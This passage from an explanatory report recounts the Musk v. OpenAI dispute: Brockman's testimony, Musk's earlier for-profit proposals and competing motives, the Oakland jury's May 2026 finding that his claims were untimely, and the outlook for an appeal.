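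Musk's lawyer Steven Molo questioned Brockman about the equity stake he had received in the for-profit company, Local News Matters reported. In an email asking Marissa Mayer, then Yahoo's chief executive, to support OpenAI, Brockman said he was personally donating $100,000, but he never did, according to *Greg Brockman is talking about the earliest days of OpenAI* (2026). TechCentral.ie's *Musk was going to hit me, OpenAI executive says at trial* reported that Brockman tried to present the diary more favorably when OpenAI's own lawyer questioned him.

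### Musk as a critic

The documents damage Musk's standing more than OpenAI's. He had wanted a for-profit company with himself as majority owner, and when that failed he proposed moving OpenAI into Tesla, an ordinary company with shareholders and no cap on their profits. In December 2018 he told OpenAI's leaders that they needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". OpenAI says it sent him the March 2019 announcement in advance, and that he asked only for a clear statement that he had no financial interest in the new company.

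Musk's lawyers also quoted him selectively. They wrote that he had insisted OpenAI remain an "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor", but the full notes of the September 2017 call they were quoting show that he asked how to move from a nonprofit to something essentially philanthropic that was a "B-corp or C-corp or something". Zvi Mowshowitz, who often criticises Altman, wrote on his blog that he found Altman's account of the split more accurate than Musk's.

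Musk could fairly answer that accepting one kind of company in 2017 did not mean accepting every later change. In the September call he said the nonprofit should still exist in some form, and nothing OpenAI has published shows him agreeing to unlimited returns for investors. He also asked the court to send any damages to a charitable trust. But by then he was running xAI, a direct competitor, and he could have benefited if the court had undone OpenAI's restructuring, as he wanted, even without receiving any of the money.

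Musk's criticism of OpenAI could be correct whatever his motives, even if he would have made the same change or a bigger one. In 2020 he complained that OpenAI should be more open and that Microsoft had captured it. Whether he was right depends on what OpenAI published and what Microsoft could control. Karen Hao, who had no stake in a competitor, also reported OpenAI's secrecy.

### The verdict in Oakland

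Musk told the jury on 28 April 2026 that "it is not okay to steal a charity", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Testifies He’s Suing OpenAI to Stop Altman’s ‘Looting’* (2026). Molo compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over and sells the Picassos. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust, by misusing gifts made for a particular charitable purpose, and of enriching themselves unjustly, and he accused Microsoft of helping them.

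On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors unanimously rejected Musk's claims in less than two hours. They found OpenAI not liable because Musk had brought his case too late (Reuters, *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the claims as "untimely" (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

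Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to Free Press Journal's *The judge and jury never actually ruled on the merits*. Because he sued in August 2024, the longer limit reached back to August 2021. OpenAI argued that he was years too late, since his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and it had created the capped-profit company in 2019. Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and OpenAI removed its profit caps. But OpenAI kept a capped structure until October 2025.

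Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) cited a New York Times report that the jury thought Musk had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021. This is easy to believe, because in September 2020, eleven months before the cut-off, he publicly accused Microsoft of capturing OpenAI.

The verdict form had eight questions, beginning with whether Musk had sued in time, according to MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026). The jurors found that he had not. Because a late claim fails regardless of its merits, they never reached the question of whether anyone had breached a trust.

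The lawyers disagreed about what the verdict meant. In Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt called it "a substantive one", while Molo called the time limit a technical defence. Savitt was partly right, because the jurors had to decide what Musk knew and when, and they did not accept his account. But the jury made no finding about whether OpenAI had remained faithful to its mission, so Savitt went too far when he said the verdict showed that Musk's stories were not facts. Musk was equally wrong to write afterwards that the only question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, since the jury did not find that they had.

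Even a verdict on the other questions would have covered only part of the public argument. Goldman explains that the court had to decide whether the founders' communications with Musk had created a formal charitable trust, and whether Altman and Brockman had violated it. OpenAI's lawyers said Musk's donations were unconditional. He could have lost on that point even if OpenAI had abandoned its original ideals, or won because of promises made to him that the public had never heard.

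Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). It is unclear whether he has done so. On a page about Musk that was online in November 2026, OpenAI wrote that "the court has affirmed" the verdict, without naming the court. The phrase may refer only to Gonzalez Rogers accepting the verdict in May.

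An appeal would be difficult for Musk. The jury was advisory, so the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, could have rejected its finding. Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) quotes a law professor who said such verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court, so the appeals judges would look mainly at Gonzalez Rogers's own decision. She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding, and appeals courts rarely overturn a trial judge's findings of fact. If Musk did win the appeal, the case would probably have to return to her court, because neither she nor the jury has decided whether OpenAI breached a charitable trust.
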